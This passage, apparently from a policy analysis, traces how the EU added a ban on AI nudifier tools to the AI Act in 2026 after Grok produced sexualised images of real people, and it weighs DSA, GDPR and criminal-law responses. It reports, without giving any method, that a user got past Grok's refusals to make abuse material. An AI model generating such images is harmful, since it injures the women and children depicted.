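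The threat was credible because France, Germany, Spain and Slovakia could block the bill together. Under the Council's voting rules, that takes at least four governments representing more than 35% of the EU's population. France, Germany and Spain have about 45% between them, and Slovakia, with little more than 1%, was the fourth government they needed. If they had carried out the threat, the Council would have had no mandate to negotiate with Parliament, and the governments that wanted to postpone the high-risk rules would have lost time they needed.

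The member states' ambassadors endorsed the position on 13 March. They still had to add a late exception allowing the police to generate synthetic child sexual abuse material to infiltrate paedophile networks, according to MLex's *Common position on AI Act changes endorsed by EU countries* (2026).

### The Commission's answer

The MEPs who had written in January waited almost eight weeks for a reply, which came in the week of the Council's move. The Commission wrote that it had examined whether systems that generate child sexual abuse material or "sexually explicit deepfake nudes" would be banned under the AI Act, and had "concluded that they would not". The Irish Times' *Apps creating child abuse content not banned under existing EU law* (2026) quoted these passages on 11 March. Barry Andrews, an Irish Fianna Fáil MEP who had signed the question, called it shocking that "nudify apps like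 Grok" were not banned. He urged Parliament, the governments and the Commission to use the omnibus talks to ban them.

The published passage of this letter concludes only that the AI Act did not ban such systems, although the MEPs had also asked about "any other EU legislation" and the letter is often described as an admission about EU law as a whole. At about the same time, four EPP members asked Virkkunen about a ban. She replied that existing laws, beginning with the DSA, were sufficient to ensure a degree of compliance, according to Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes does not convince*. The two answers give rather different impressions but are compatible, because the DSA can oblige X to deal with what appears on its platform even if nothing in the AI Act forbids a company to sell a nudifier. Still, they suggest that the Commission was less eager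 for a ban in March than Virkkunen had sounded in January.

The dates don't support the claim in The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* that the letter supplied the political impetus for the amendment. Spain and France had put forward their proposals weeks earlier, and the Council's draft contained a ban by the morning of 10 March. The Commission said in its reply that member states and MEPs were already proposing to add such systems to the omnibus. More plausibly, the letter helped at the end, by making it hard for anyone in Parliament to argue that the AI Act was already clear enough.

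The campaigner Jackie Fox also addressed MEPs that week, for International Women's Day. After relentless online abuse led to her daughter's death, she had campaigned successfully for an Irish law against sharing intimate images without consent. She asked for that law to cover AI-generated images too. Her proposal was aimed at the people who make and share the images, not at the companies behind the tools.

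### What MEPs agreed on 11 March

Parliament's own negotiators, Kokalari, McNamara and the shadow rapporteurs, reached the agreement among themselves at a meeting on Wednesday 11 March. *EU lawmakers agree draft AI law amendments, includes ban on sexual deepfakes* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported it that evening. The Next Web described it as a compromise between centre-right and centre-left. McNamara said that "some technical negotiations are still ongoing" (Duball and White, *MEPs reach preliminary political agreement on AI omnibus*), and the negotiators planned another technical meeting for 13 March.

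The compromise text dated that day would ban the use of AI to produce realistic images or videos of an identifiable person's private parts, or of sexual activity, without the person's consent. It would exempt systems with effective measures to prevent such images, which partly addressed the earlier worry about general-purpose models. Stieffatre, in *MEPs finalise their negotiations on report revising AI Act*, wrote that the MEPs were following the Council's example, though Parliament had been discussing amendments since February.

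The ban was one item in a package that mostly concerned other things. The committees wrote the package into their joint position a week later. European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence* and Niestadt (2026), in *Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI*, set out its contents, which compare with the Commission's bill as follows:

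| Subject | Commission's bill, November 2025 | MEPs' position, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nudifiers | No ban | New ban in Article 5 |
| High-risk rules for sensitive uses | Once standards or guidance are ready, by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | Once standards or guidance are ready, by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
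| Machine-readable marking by AI systems already on sale | From 2 February 2027 | From 2 November 2026 |
| Registering systems that their providers consider exempt from the high-risk rules | No longer required | Required, in simplified form |
| AI in products that sector laws already regulate, such as toys | AI Act duties remain, but start later | Lighter AI Act duties |

The last item was the centre-right's main gain. Kokalari defended it by saying that Europe should not "punish companies who introduce innovative AI features in safe products". It was also a priority for Svenja Hahn, a German liberal and shadow rapporteur, who called the result "a major win for European businesses and jobs" in *Renew delivers nudification ban and simplified AI Rules* (Petre, 2026). Businesses also got certainty about dates. According to Niestadt, CCIA Europe, a lobby group for technology companies, had asked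 for the two fixed deadlines that the MEPs chose.

Left-wing members got the ban and recovered some of what the Commission had wanted to remove from the AI Act. Civil society groups had written in February to ask for the registration duty back. The MEPs restored it and halved the extra time the Commission had offered for marking AI output. Industry disliked these changes, though neither of the two complaints that Duball and White report was about nudifiers. Marco Leto Barone of the Information Technology Industry Council told them that the shorter period would cause legal uncertainty and that restoring registration was a missed opportunity to simplify the law. In a joint letter, 48 European trade associations demanded further relief.

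What the liberals gave up is less clear. McNamara said that "Renew pushed for it and we got it over the line", although Digital Watch had earlier placed the liberals among the hesitant groups. Both accounts may be accurate, since Cifrová Ostrihoňová had called for a ban as early as 8 January while Hahn concentrated on industrial AI. The Greens were in the most awkward position, because Van Sparrentak had organised the January appeal but her group got the ban in a package whose concessions to industry it opposed.

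Putting everything in one bill made the ban easier to pass. Members who cared mostly about postponing the high-risk rules had no reason to hold up the bill over nudifiers, and members who disliked the postponement could stop it only by also voting against the ban. But a single bill also meant that the ban would fail if talks on toys and machinery failed.

### Was Grok the cause?

The timing suggests that Grok triggered the ban. The Commission's bill, published six weeks before the surge on X, did not include one, although nudifier sites had been operating for years and the case of the Spanish schoolgirls was two years old. The Commission had also already missed its deadline for reviewing the prohibited practices. Within three weeks of the surge, 57 MEPs had asked for a ban and the responsible commissioner was considering it.

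The negotiators' accounts agree with the dates. La Moncloa states that Spain made its proposal following the controversy over Grok. The Spanish government had an interest in claiming credit for the ban, but no obvious reason to exaggerate Grok's part in it. Eunews (2026), an Italian news site, also concluded that the Grok case had prompted the EU to act, and wrote that Kokalari had made this clear. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green who negotiated on the omnibus, said the EU's efforts "are not only about Grok" but about how much power people are willing to give AI to degrade others. His remark concerns the purpose of the ban and is consistent with Grok having started the process.

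The law's official reasons do not mention Grok. The text that the negotiators agreed in May refers to the "deployment and widespread use" of AI systems that make non-consensual intimate material and child sexual abuse material, and to the need to keep Article 5 under review (Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026)). A general law is unlikely to name one company's product, so the omission is weak evidence against Grok's influence. The Next Web reported in March that the Commission expected to finish the overdue review in April. The Commission might also have recommended a ban on nudifiers through that review, but without the omnibus, the ban would have required a separate bill.

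There were demands for a ban before the scandal. Petre writes that a Renew policy paper adopted in 2025 called for a clear prohibition on AI systems that undress people. The claim comes from the group's own press release marking a success, but it helps to explain why some liberals had a demand ready by 8 January. It doesn't explain why other groups and four governments took up the demand in the following weeks.

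In December 2025, shortly before the surge, the British government announced a plan to ban nudification apps, which offered the EU a possible model. According to a text in TheyWorkForYou's *House of Commons* (2026), the government's commitments by early February covered only products made for that purpose, a weakness that Grok had exposed. Grok is a general chatbot, so such a ban might well not have covered it. The French and Spanish proposals of February had a similar limit, since they referred to systems "intended" to make such images. The British plan may have made the idea of a ban more familiar, but none of the EU negotiators quoted here gave it as a reason.

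The most important of the other causes was the omnibus bill, which was already open to amendment. This allowed four governments to force the matter, and the ban went from a Spanish proposal to the positions of both Parliament and the Council in about two months. Without the open bill, a ban would probably not have been in force by the end of 2026. But the bill had been open to amendment since November, and no one is recorded as having tried to add a ban until January, so the Grok scandal best explains why the EU acted when it did.

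### From the committees to the Official Journal

The IMCO and LIBE committees adopted the joint position on 18 March by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. Van Sparrentak called it "a huge win, especially for women and children in Europe" in The News' *EU lawmakers back ban on sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026). The plenary approved the position on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026). Negotiations with the Council could then begin.

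Parliament and the Council now both wanted a ban, so most of the remaining conflict was over industry. Parliament hoped to take twelve product laws out of the AI Act's direct scope. The talks were due to end in late April, but the negotiators postponed them because the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, was seeking an exemption for German industry, according to The Brussels Times' *EU agrees to water-down AI rules but bans deepfake nude apps*. Germany had helped to force the ban into the Council's position in March, but its demand for an exemption was now delaying the bill that contained the ban. The Greens said afterwards that the lobbying had endangered the ban (Greens/EFA's *AI trilogue deal to ban AI nudifier tools*).

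The third trilogue lasted nine hours and ended in the early morning of 7 May. The Council accepted the transfer of only one of the twelve laws, the one on machinery, as Kokalari explained in Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules*. The negotiators kept the fixed dates for the high-risk rules, moved the deadline for marking AI output to 2 December 2026, and set the ban to start the same day. The Commission had not proposed a ban, but it included the ban in the headline of its press release, *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026).

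Parliament approved the final text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament's *AI Act*). The share of votes in favour had fallen from 89% in March to 65%, almost entirely because of the abstentions. The vote covered the whole package, and the ban is unlikely to be the reason support fell. *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear* (Soares, 2026) called the ban one of the most widely supported measures in the bill. The conservative ECR group, for example, welcomed it but complained that the rest of the package gave companies too little relief. Its negotiator, Assita Kanko, called the result "a small step for businesses and a giant step for women" (ECR Group's *Nudifier ban adopted, but AI Omnibus falls short on simplification*).

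The Council gave final approval on 29 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*. The presidents of the Parliament and the Council signed the regulation on 8 July, and the EU published it in the Official Journal on 24 July, three days before it entered into force. Companies then had just over four months to make their systems comply before the ban applied on 2 December, the date confirmed in the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

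## The main views on the ban

Hardly anyone in the debate over the ban defended nudifiers. People disagreed about whom the law should hold responsible (the maker of the tool, the platform that shows the picture or the person who asks for it) and about how much a new law would add to existing ones. The camps overlap, and supporters of the ban raised some of the best objections to it.

### Stop the tools at source

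The MEPs who negotiated the ban believed that existing law intervened too late and in too few places. According to Heinz and Batista Cabanas's Euronews article *How the EU plans to ban non-consensual ‘nudifier apps’*, McNamara spoke of a perceived "lacuna in the law", which the omnibus gave Parliament a chance to fill.

Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original AI Act, told IAPP that it left out a ban on nudifiers because governments then considered bans "almost toxic". Caroli thinks only "a massive cross-country scandal" could have persuaded them to forbid the apps.

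The first argument for the ban is that the DSA acts too late. It requires a platform to remove an illegal picture once the platform knows about it, but by then the picture has been made and others may have copied it. Prabhat Agarwal, who heads the Commission's unit for digital services and platforms, told a parliamentary hearing on 26 January that the DSA regulates platforms' systems and processes, not individual pictures. He said the fastest remedy for a single illegal picture is a removal order from a national authority, which a platform can carry out within hours. But a picture can spread widely in that time, and the order does not stop the tool from making another.

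The DSA also leaves out many of the tools, such as ClothOff. MEPs warned in their January letter that enforcement against large platforms alone could leave similar apps running elsewhere, according to Digital Watch's *EU lawmakers push limits on AI nudity apps*.

Lagodinsky added a practical reason for targeting companies rather than users: "we cannot enforce human behaviour here. So, we are going against the technology itself." Heinz and Batista Cabanas cite a UNICEF study of 11 countries, which found that at least 1.2 million children had their images turned into sexual deepfakes in 2025. This supports his argument, because the police could not investigate nearly that many cases and far fewer companies supply the tools.

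Finally, the negotiators argued that companies can prevent most of this abuse and have no good excuse for failing to. Greens/EFA's *AI ‘nudifier ban’ will protect women and children in EU* quotes Markéta Gregorová, a Pirate Party MEP who negotiated for the Greens in the civil liberties committee, as saying that companies "can no longer turn a blind eye to how their products are used". It also quotes her colleague Kim van Sparrentak, who objected that the tools had made it easy to commit a sexual crime "within two clicks on anyone". Gregorová later told Soares that the cost would be minimal, because most AI providers don't want such images and already have measures against them.

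If all this is right, the law should act before a tool reaches the market. But Gregorová's point about cost also suggests a limit to what the ban can achieve. If most providers already do what it requires, its value depends on changing the behaviour of the rest, including companies like xAI, which have a lot to lose in Europe, and companies like the one behind ClothOff, which exist to sell nudified pictures and may ignore European law.

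### Enforce the law that already exists

On 3 December, the day after the ban began to apply, the legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle (2026) asked in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* whether Europe needed more AI regulation or enforcement of the rules it had. Vergnolle did not call for the ban's repeal, but argued that the Grok scandal happened because X failed to do what the DSA required, and that a new prohibition would not correct this.

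X has published three of the annual risk reports that the DSA requires, and none mentioned Grok as a risk. Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between X and the chatbot and concluded that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have included it. The reports treated protecting minors mainly as a matter of checking ages and keeping children off the platform. That approach does not cover a child who has never used X but whose photograph somebody else posts there. One report rated the spread of CSAM a "low risk item".

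Vergnolle also points to signs that xAI spent little on prevention. Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025, while the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the last quarter.

The regulators come into the argument because platforms send these reports to the Commission and also publish them. Anyone at the Commission who read X's reports could have noticed that its chatbot was missing. Vergnolle wants the Commission to use its investigation of X to establish that platforms can't leave out integrated services as they please. If it can't get results in a case involving CSAM, where the illegality is least in doubt, Vergnolle sees little hope for the DSA in harder areas such as disinformation and addictive design. (Vergnolle treats the Center for Countering Digital Hate's 23,000 images of children as a count of CSAM, which it is not, but the argument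 requires only that some of Grok's output was CSAM.)

The Commission had its own reasons to favor this view. In January, Virkkunen listed the AI Act, the DSA, and the directives protecting children and women as laws that the EU could already use. Pascarella (2026) noted in *Deepfakes on X* that the images were still circulating at the time. Seven weeks later, the Commission had to tell MEPs that the AI Act did not ban the tools.

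Vergnolle's strongest point is that a company that neglects one legal duty may well neglect another unless neglect is penalised. Vergnolle also mentions that the US government is pressing for weaker enforcement of the DSA, but it could just as easily do the same with the AI Act. A new law would not necessarily be quicker to enforce, either. Agarwal told the January hearing that companies fight the Commission over whether it has used "the right procedural vehicles", and their lawyers can do the same under the AI Act. However, better enforcement of the DSA would do little about nudifiers that operate outside the large platforms, and Vergnolle's article is almost entirely about X.

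### The ban leaves victims with too little

In *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*, Marie Seck and Magdalena Maier (2026) of the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, welcomed the proposed ban but pointed out that it would miss much. They wrote on 31 March about the versions that Parliament and the Council had taken into the trilogues.

Seck and Maier argued that a woman whom strangers have put in a bikini can suffer badly even though the picture shows no nudity. Both versions of the ban covered only realistic images of intimate parts or of sexually explicit activity, so many of the pictures that caused the scandal would "not necessarily fall under such a ban". The final law kept the same two categories, according to the text quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). Seck and Maier thought the problem showed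 the limits of any legal solution, and wanted a broader effort to discourage people from making such images rather than simply a wider ban.

Silvia Semenzin, a researcher on digital violence, told Soares that AI tools can show a Muslim woman without her hijab, which some women would experience as a serious violation of their privacy even though the image isn't sexual. Belén Luna Sanz, an advocate for women's and digital rights, said that ideas of what is intimate vary between cultures and even between individuals.

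Luna Sanz also objected that the ban protects only identifiable people, which she thought set the threshold for protection significantly higher. A face, a name, a location or an online identifier can be enough to identify someone. Most nudified photographs keep the face, so the requirement probably matters most when the face is hidden or cropped out and friends recognise the woman from a tattoo or her bedroom. She still valued the ban for making companies responsible as well as the abusers.

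Semenzin's main argument was that whoever makes or shares an image should have to prove they had consent, rather than victims having to prove they didn't give it once the image is circulating. According to Soares, companies whose tools make intimate content are expected under the agreement to have reliable ways of collecting and demonstrating consent. This partly addresses Semenzin's concern as it applies to companies, but it doesn't help a woman in a dispute with the man who posted her picture.

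Other supporters wanted to add to the ban. *AI-generated child sexual abuse*, a statement by the Internet Watch Foundation, called for a prohibition on nudifying platforms and for compulsory testing of AI systems before release, arguing that "permitting testing is not the same as requiring it". The charity also wanted the revised EU directive on child sexual abuse not to exempt people who make or keep such material for personal use. This would cover conduct outside the ban, since the AI Act does not regulate private users.

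A fine under the AI Act may punish the company, but the woman in the picture receives nothing from it. *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence*, by AlgorithmWatch, a human rights organisation based in Berlin and Zurich, calls for places where victims can expect to be believed, easy access to therapy, and a review of whether victims should be compensated when illegal pictures stay online too long.

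### The ban could harm lawful tools and speech

The opposite worry is that the ban may be too broad. Companies and developers use the same image models for advertising, medical illustration, films and family photographs, and nobody can guarantee that a model will never produce a forbidden picture. If the law punished every failure, it would in effect punish people for publishing any image model.

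Supporters of the ban make the most careful version of this argument. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), in *Addition to the AI Act*, a policy brief for AlgorithmWatch, wrote that it is "virtually impossible" to guarantee that nobody will get round a system's safeguards, so making a company liable for every conceivable use of its product would be a serious problem. They wanted the ban to apply only to systems that make these images easier to create and lack adequate safeguards. They thought systems that people can misuse only with considerable effort should stay legal.

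Their main concern was open-source AI. A developer who publishes a model for anyone to download can't monitor how people use it, or recall it if somebody removes the safeguards. Under their proposal, whoever removes the safeguards would be liable, and the prohibition would apply to the altered system. Without such a rule, a cautious developer might publish nothing, while people running nudifier sites would keep using models they had already downloaded.

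Exempting systems with safeguards reduces this problem, but companies then need to know which safeguards are good enough. Seck and Maier complained that neither Parliament's nor the Council's version gave much detail, and expected that providers would interpret "effectiveness" differently. They proposed requiring companies to explain their safeguards in enough detail for independent technologists to test them.

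Uncertainty about what the ban covers may restrict lawful speech. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company that is unsure whether a picture is legal has a financial reason to refuse it, so it may also block nude art, sex education, or erotic images that adults make of themselves. Seck and Maier accepted that the ban would involve such trade-offs and asked legislators to be realistic about them.

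A system that allows intimate pictures of real people with their consent needs a way to check that consent. Seck and Maier warned that such checks could endanger people's privacy, especially that of sex workers, who may have good reason not to give an AI company their identity documents. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, however, wanted to make consent requests compulsory for depictions of real people, except in art and satire.

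Industry's complaints about the omnibus were mostly about other things, which fits Gregorová's claim that most providers had little to fear from the ban.

xAI has been less accommodating in the United States. Minnesota's legislature passed a law against AI nudification by 197 votes to one, and xAI sued the state on 27 July, five days before the law was due to take effect. A court refused to halt the law on 31 July and again in September, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). A federal appeals court then blocked it temporarily, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reported on 2 October. xAI argues that the law is unconstitutional. The temporary block does not decide that question, and an American ruling on it would not bind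 the EU.

### The user is responsible

X and Musk put the responsibility on the person who asks for the image. One user wrote that criticising Grok was "like blaming a pen for writing something bad", since the person holding the pen decides what to write. Musk replied on 3 January that users would face penalties for making illegal images. Soap Central's *We’re not kidding* reproduced the exchange. According to Ars Technica, X's safety team extended the warning to anyone "using or prompting Grok". Fortune (2026) noted that X did not deny that Grok had produced the images.

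On this view, the law should find and punish the user, because a crime requires somebody who chooses to commit it. The user chooses the photograph, asks for the alteration and knows whether the person pictured has agreed. The tool has no intentions of its own, and because it has many lawful uses, restricting or banning it would be unfair to everybody else. People make the same argument about other products.

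About six months later xAI took this position to court by suing a South Carolina man who was already facing criminal charges. It alleged that he had used Grok to make child sexual abuse material. The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* described the case as apparently the first of its kind by an AI company. According to the complaint, the man opened accounts under false identities, and Grok refused his requests before he defeated its safeguards. xAI also said that it had suspended more than 52,000 accounts and sent more than 73,000 reports to the American clearing house for child abuse reports, leading to nearly 250 arrests in 2026.

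If those figures are accurate, going after users achieves something, and Lagodinsky was too pessimistic about enforcing the law against individuals. But the complaint also weakens the comparison with a pen, because Grok, by xAI's own account, can refuse a request. How often it refuses depends largely on xAI's choices, and Reuters had found in January that not every user had to get around its safeguards.

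According to Sumsub (2026), a company that sells identity checks, Musk also shared a post complaining that critics had singled out Grok when people misused many other apps in the same way. This is a weak defence of Grok but quite a good argument for a general ban on such tools. The MEPs had cited much the same fact to explain why a case against X would not be enough.

### Which views are compatible

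Many people hold most of these views at once. AlgorithmWatch wanted the ban, faster and harsher enforcement of the DSA, and punishment for the men who make the images. On 15 January, members of the European Parliament demanded a ban, and on 20 January they debated "fully enforcing the EU's digital rules", in the words of Greens/EFA's *Grok/AI* (2026). Vergnolle's doubts are mainly about priorities, and would matter most if work on the new ban took staff and attention away from the case against X.

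Punishing users is compatible with regulating companies. A country can convict drunk drivers and still require carmakers to fit working brakes. The two approaches conflict only if users alone are responsible, a position X moved away from when it restricted Grok in January.

It is hard to satisfy both the people who find the ban too narrow and those who fear it will harm lawful tools. A filter can recognise a bikini, but it can't determine from the picture alone whether the woman wearing it is a model in an advertisement or a victim whose photo a stranger has altered. Extending the ban to bikinis, or to pictures of women without their hijabs, would protect more victims but also risk blocking many more harmless pictures.

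Some organisations supported the aim of the ban but opposed the bill that contained it. In June, European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil rights groups, and eight other organisations urged MEPs to reject the whole omnibus because it delayed and weakened other protections in the AI Act. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026) called the new prohibitions rushed and said they had gone "through the wrong process", since Article 112 of the Act already provided for reviews of the banned practices. AlgorithmWatch, one of the eight, had welcomed the ban in April. AlgorithmWatch's summary, *The AI Omnibus*, acknowledged that the harms were "real and severe" but warned that a "headline ban" should not distract from the rest of the deal. However, the Commission was already late with the review that these groups preferred.

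Four questions remain. McNamara and Vergnolle disagree on whether existing law was enough to deal with Grok. Seck and Maier doubt that the ban covers many of the Grok images that prompted it. Nearly everyone accepts that companies with good safeguards should be exempt, but they disagree on how good the safeguards must be. It is also unclear who can enforce the ban. In late November, 81 MEPs warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for doing so, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

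## Whether existing law already forbade what happened

At the end of 2025, no EU law specifically prohibited offering a nudifier, but several laws covered related conduct. The DSA applied to the pictures that X displayed, data protection law to the photographs that Grok processed, and criminal law to some of the people who asked for the altered images. The AI Act had rules on labelling and on the largest models. McNamara's "lacuna" and Vergnolle's complaint about weak enforcement can therefore both be right, depending on the company and the conduct.

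### What the DSA required of X

Other EU laws and national law determine which pictures are illegal, and the DSA sets out what online services must do about illegal content. Platforms of every size must remove it, but none has a general duty to monitor what users post, as Seck and Maier explain. CSAM is illegal throughout the EU, so X had to take it down everywhere. Fake nudes of adults were illegal in many member states but not all.

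If removal had been the only remedy, Julie Yukari would have had to seek it for each new version of her picture. Very large platforms such as X also have duties that start earlier. X must report every year to the Commission and the public on its systemic risks, which expressly include illegal content and gender-based violence, and on what it has done about them. It must also carry out a separate assessment before introducing any function likely to have a critical impact on its risks, and send that report to the Commission. Of all the rules in force in December 2025, this second requirement came closest to preventing the scandal, because it applied before anyone had made a picture.

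Seck and Maier argue that when a new editing feature leads to large numbers of intimate images, the platform more than likely made no good-faith assessment and clearly broke the DSA. This inference is somewhat hasty as a general rule, since a company can study a risk honestly and still misjudge it. It is more convincing for X because EPIC had issued a public warning four months earlier, so a careful assessment could hardly have missed the danger.

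X may dispute which launch triggered the duty. Seck and Maier have the December editing feature in mind, but people made most of the public images by mentioning @Grok, which had been able to edit photographs since about April. An honest assessment of the December feature alone could have left out the way most of those images were made.

X may also dispute whether Grok belongs in its reports. In *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, a note for the European Audiovisual Observatory, Bellissens (2026) assumes that both X and Grok are subject to the DSA. X's three annual reports imply otherwise, since they never assessed Grok. Vergnolle drew on corporate law and distinguished three variants of Grok, and concluded that the reports should have covered Grok as part of X's service or a related system. Omitting Grok from the earliest report might be excused, because few X users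 had it at first, but omitting it from the latest could not.

One report rated the spread of CSAM a low risk even though it called the subject a "highly adversarial area", meaning that offenders try to get round the controls. That rating may have been defensible for a platform whose users upload material from elsewhere, but it was not defensible for one with a built-in image generator, which the reports did not cover.

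### The Commission's case against X

The Commission had sent X questions about Grok before the scandal, on 19 September 2025, according to IT-Online, a South African technology news site. On 8 January 2026, while @Grok was still posting sexualised images in large numbers, the Commission ordered X to keep all its internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026. Such an order preserves evidence and is not a finding of wrongdoing.

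The European Commission opened the formal investigation on 26 January. Its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) says the investigation will examine whether X diligently assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its platform, and whether it submitted the separate report before deployment. The Commission wrote that the risks "seem to have materialised", exposing people in the EU to serious harm. On the same day, it widened an older investigation into how X recommends posts, because X had announced a switch to a system based on Grok.

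SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026), a report from a British association for technology law, lists the provisions at stake as Articles 34(1) and (2), 35(1) and 42(2) of the DSA. It also says the Commission had asked X to produce a risk assessment. But the Commission's own announcement is worse for X, because it describes an investigation into whether X had already made the assessment, as the law required.

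The Commission can order a platform to take interim measures in urgent cases, but in January it saw no need to. heise online's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X* attributes this to X's repeated attempts to adjust its filters. Alexandra Geese, a German Green MEP, welcomed the investigation, saying the Commission was finally using its best weapon. By then @Grok was posting far fewer sexualised images, although journalists could still get them from Grok in February.

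More than ten months later the investigation was still open, and Vergnolle, writing on 3 December, treated its outcome as undecided. Two other Commission decisions about X did not settle the Grok case. In early December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for deceptive design, poor transparency about advertising and denying data to researchers. In July 2026 it approved X's plan for complying with the DSA, as MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reported.

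Other DSA cases have taken longer than ten months. The proceedings that ended in the €120 million fine began in December 2023 and took two years. At that pace, a decision on Grok would come in early 2028. A case about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram has taken even longer. The Commission opened it in April 2024 and reached only preliminary findings on 3 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Meta can now study the file and reply before any final decision. The Grok case might move faster, since much of the evidence was public and the central question, whether X wrote a report on time, is simple.

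The Commission's handling of weak risk assessments elsewhere is more helpful to its case. Sarah K (2026), in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, an article for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, describes two examples. The Commission fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million after finding that its assessment relied on general information about online retail and neglected the risks of Temu's own service. In preliminary findings on children under 13, it called Meta's assessment "incomplete and arbitrary". If a platform can break the law by submitting an assessment that is too general, X will find it hard to defend reports that left out its image generator.

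### Data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when an organisation processes information about an identifiable person, which includes a photograph of a recognisable face. The organisation needs a legal basis, such as consent, to process the photograph. It must also build safeguards into its products and carry out an impact assessment before any processing likely to put people's rights at high risk.

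None of these duties depends on how much of the body a picture shows, so the GDPR is broader than most of the other laws discussed here. A woman whom Grok has put in a bikini may have no complaint under a law on intimate images, but the company has still altered her photograph at a stranger's request, without her consent.

In December 2025, before the surge, Italy's data protection authority issued a measure on deepfakes, which is quoted in Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*. It held that a company needs a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR and must also meet one of the conditions in Article 9(2) for using especially sensitive information, such as data about a person's sex life. In January 2026 it warned that Grok's images could involve serious breaches of the GDPR and even crimes.

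Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which is X's lead regulator because X has its European base in Dublin, announced an inquiry on 17 February 2026. Privacy International at one point describes it as an investigation of xAI, but the regulator's statement names X's Irish company. The inquiry covers four articles of the GDPR: the basic principles of processing (Article 5), its legal basis (Article 6), data protection by design (Article 25) and the impact assessment (Article 35). The impact assessment resembles the DSA's separate risk report, so two regulators are now asking X much the same question about what it examined before it let Grok edit people's photographs.

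The Irish regulator has not announced a decision. In November, it responded to another complaint about X by asking the company to stop training AI models on information about other people that its agent, Grok Bot, had collected. X confirmed that it had suspended the practice, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*. This has no direct bearing on the image inquiry, but it suggests that a regulator can sometimes change what X does long before reaching a formal decision.

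The GDPR exempts purely personal activity, so a man who makes a fake nude for himself at home may well not be covered, even if the company whose tool he used is. It also contains no rule about nudification, so regulators have to derive one from general principles, and a company can contest each step in court.

### Criminal law and the 2024 Directive

The criminal law was already clear on sexual images of children. Directive 2011/93/EU obliged every member state to punish people who make or distribute child sexual abuse material. The difficulty was finding the offenders and showing that a given picture met the definition.

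The law protected adults unevenly. Clare McGlynn, the law professor who criticised Grok's spicy mode, had surveyed national laws with two colleagues in *Image-Based Sexual Abuse and EU Law* (Rigotti, McGlynn and Benning, 2024). They found that some laws protected "sexual" images and others "private" or "intimate" ones, and that few dealt with pictures altered by AI. Several countries required proof that the victim had suffered harm, or that the offender had a particular motive. Many of those who asked Grok for bikini pictures could have said they were joining in a joke, which would have made such a motive hard to prove.

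Directive (EU) 2024/1385 on violence against women is meant to even out these differences. The EU adopted it in May 2024, and member states have until 14 June 2027 to put it into national law. Generally, nobody can be convicted under a directive itself, so in January 2026 it protected victims only in countries that had already passed laws to implement it.

The Directive's offence for altered images requires someone to make or alter material so that a person appears to be engaged in sexually explicit activities, and then make it accessible to the public. The person shown must not have consented, and the conduct must be likely to cause serious harm. Seck and Maier quote a condensed version that also mentions "the intimate parts of a person", but in the Directive those words belong to a separate offence of publishing intimate material and are not repeated in the clause on making and altering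 images. A nudifier's fake picture of a woman standing naked shows intimate parts but arguably no sexual activity, so a court would have to decide whether either clause covers it.

The words "accessible to the public" also exclude many pictures. @Grok's public replies on X would meet this condition. A picture a man makes in the Grok app and keeps on his phone would not, and one he shows to two friends probably wouldn't either. Bikini pictures fall outside the offence for the same reason that they largely fall outside the AI Act's ban. Member states may go further than the Directive requires, and Rigotti and colleagues thought they would have to in order to protect victims properly.

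Both directives deal mainly with the people who make and share the images. A company can be criminally liable in some circumstances, and France is where prosecutors have pursued that possibility with X. The Paris prosecutor's office was already investigating the platform when the scandal began, and in January 2026, shortly before the search of X's Paris office, it added Grok's sexual deepfakes to the case. Vergnolle cites a Le Monde report of 21 March that prosecutors suspect Musk of having encouraged the controversy to inflate X's value. If they could prove this, the case would be about deliberate conduct rather than carelessness. It is still a suspicion, and Musk's bikini posts on 31 December could also have been meant as jokes.

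Outside the EU, authorities in Britain, India, Indonesia, Malaysia, Japan and the Philippines opened investigations, demanded removals or temporarily blocked Grok, according to Privacy International. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, and its data protection authority are each conducting an inquiry. Vergnolle also mentions lawsuits against xAI alleging that it trained its model on CSAM and failed to adopt "industry-standard guardrails".

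### The AI Act without the ban

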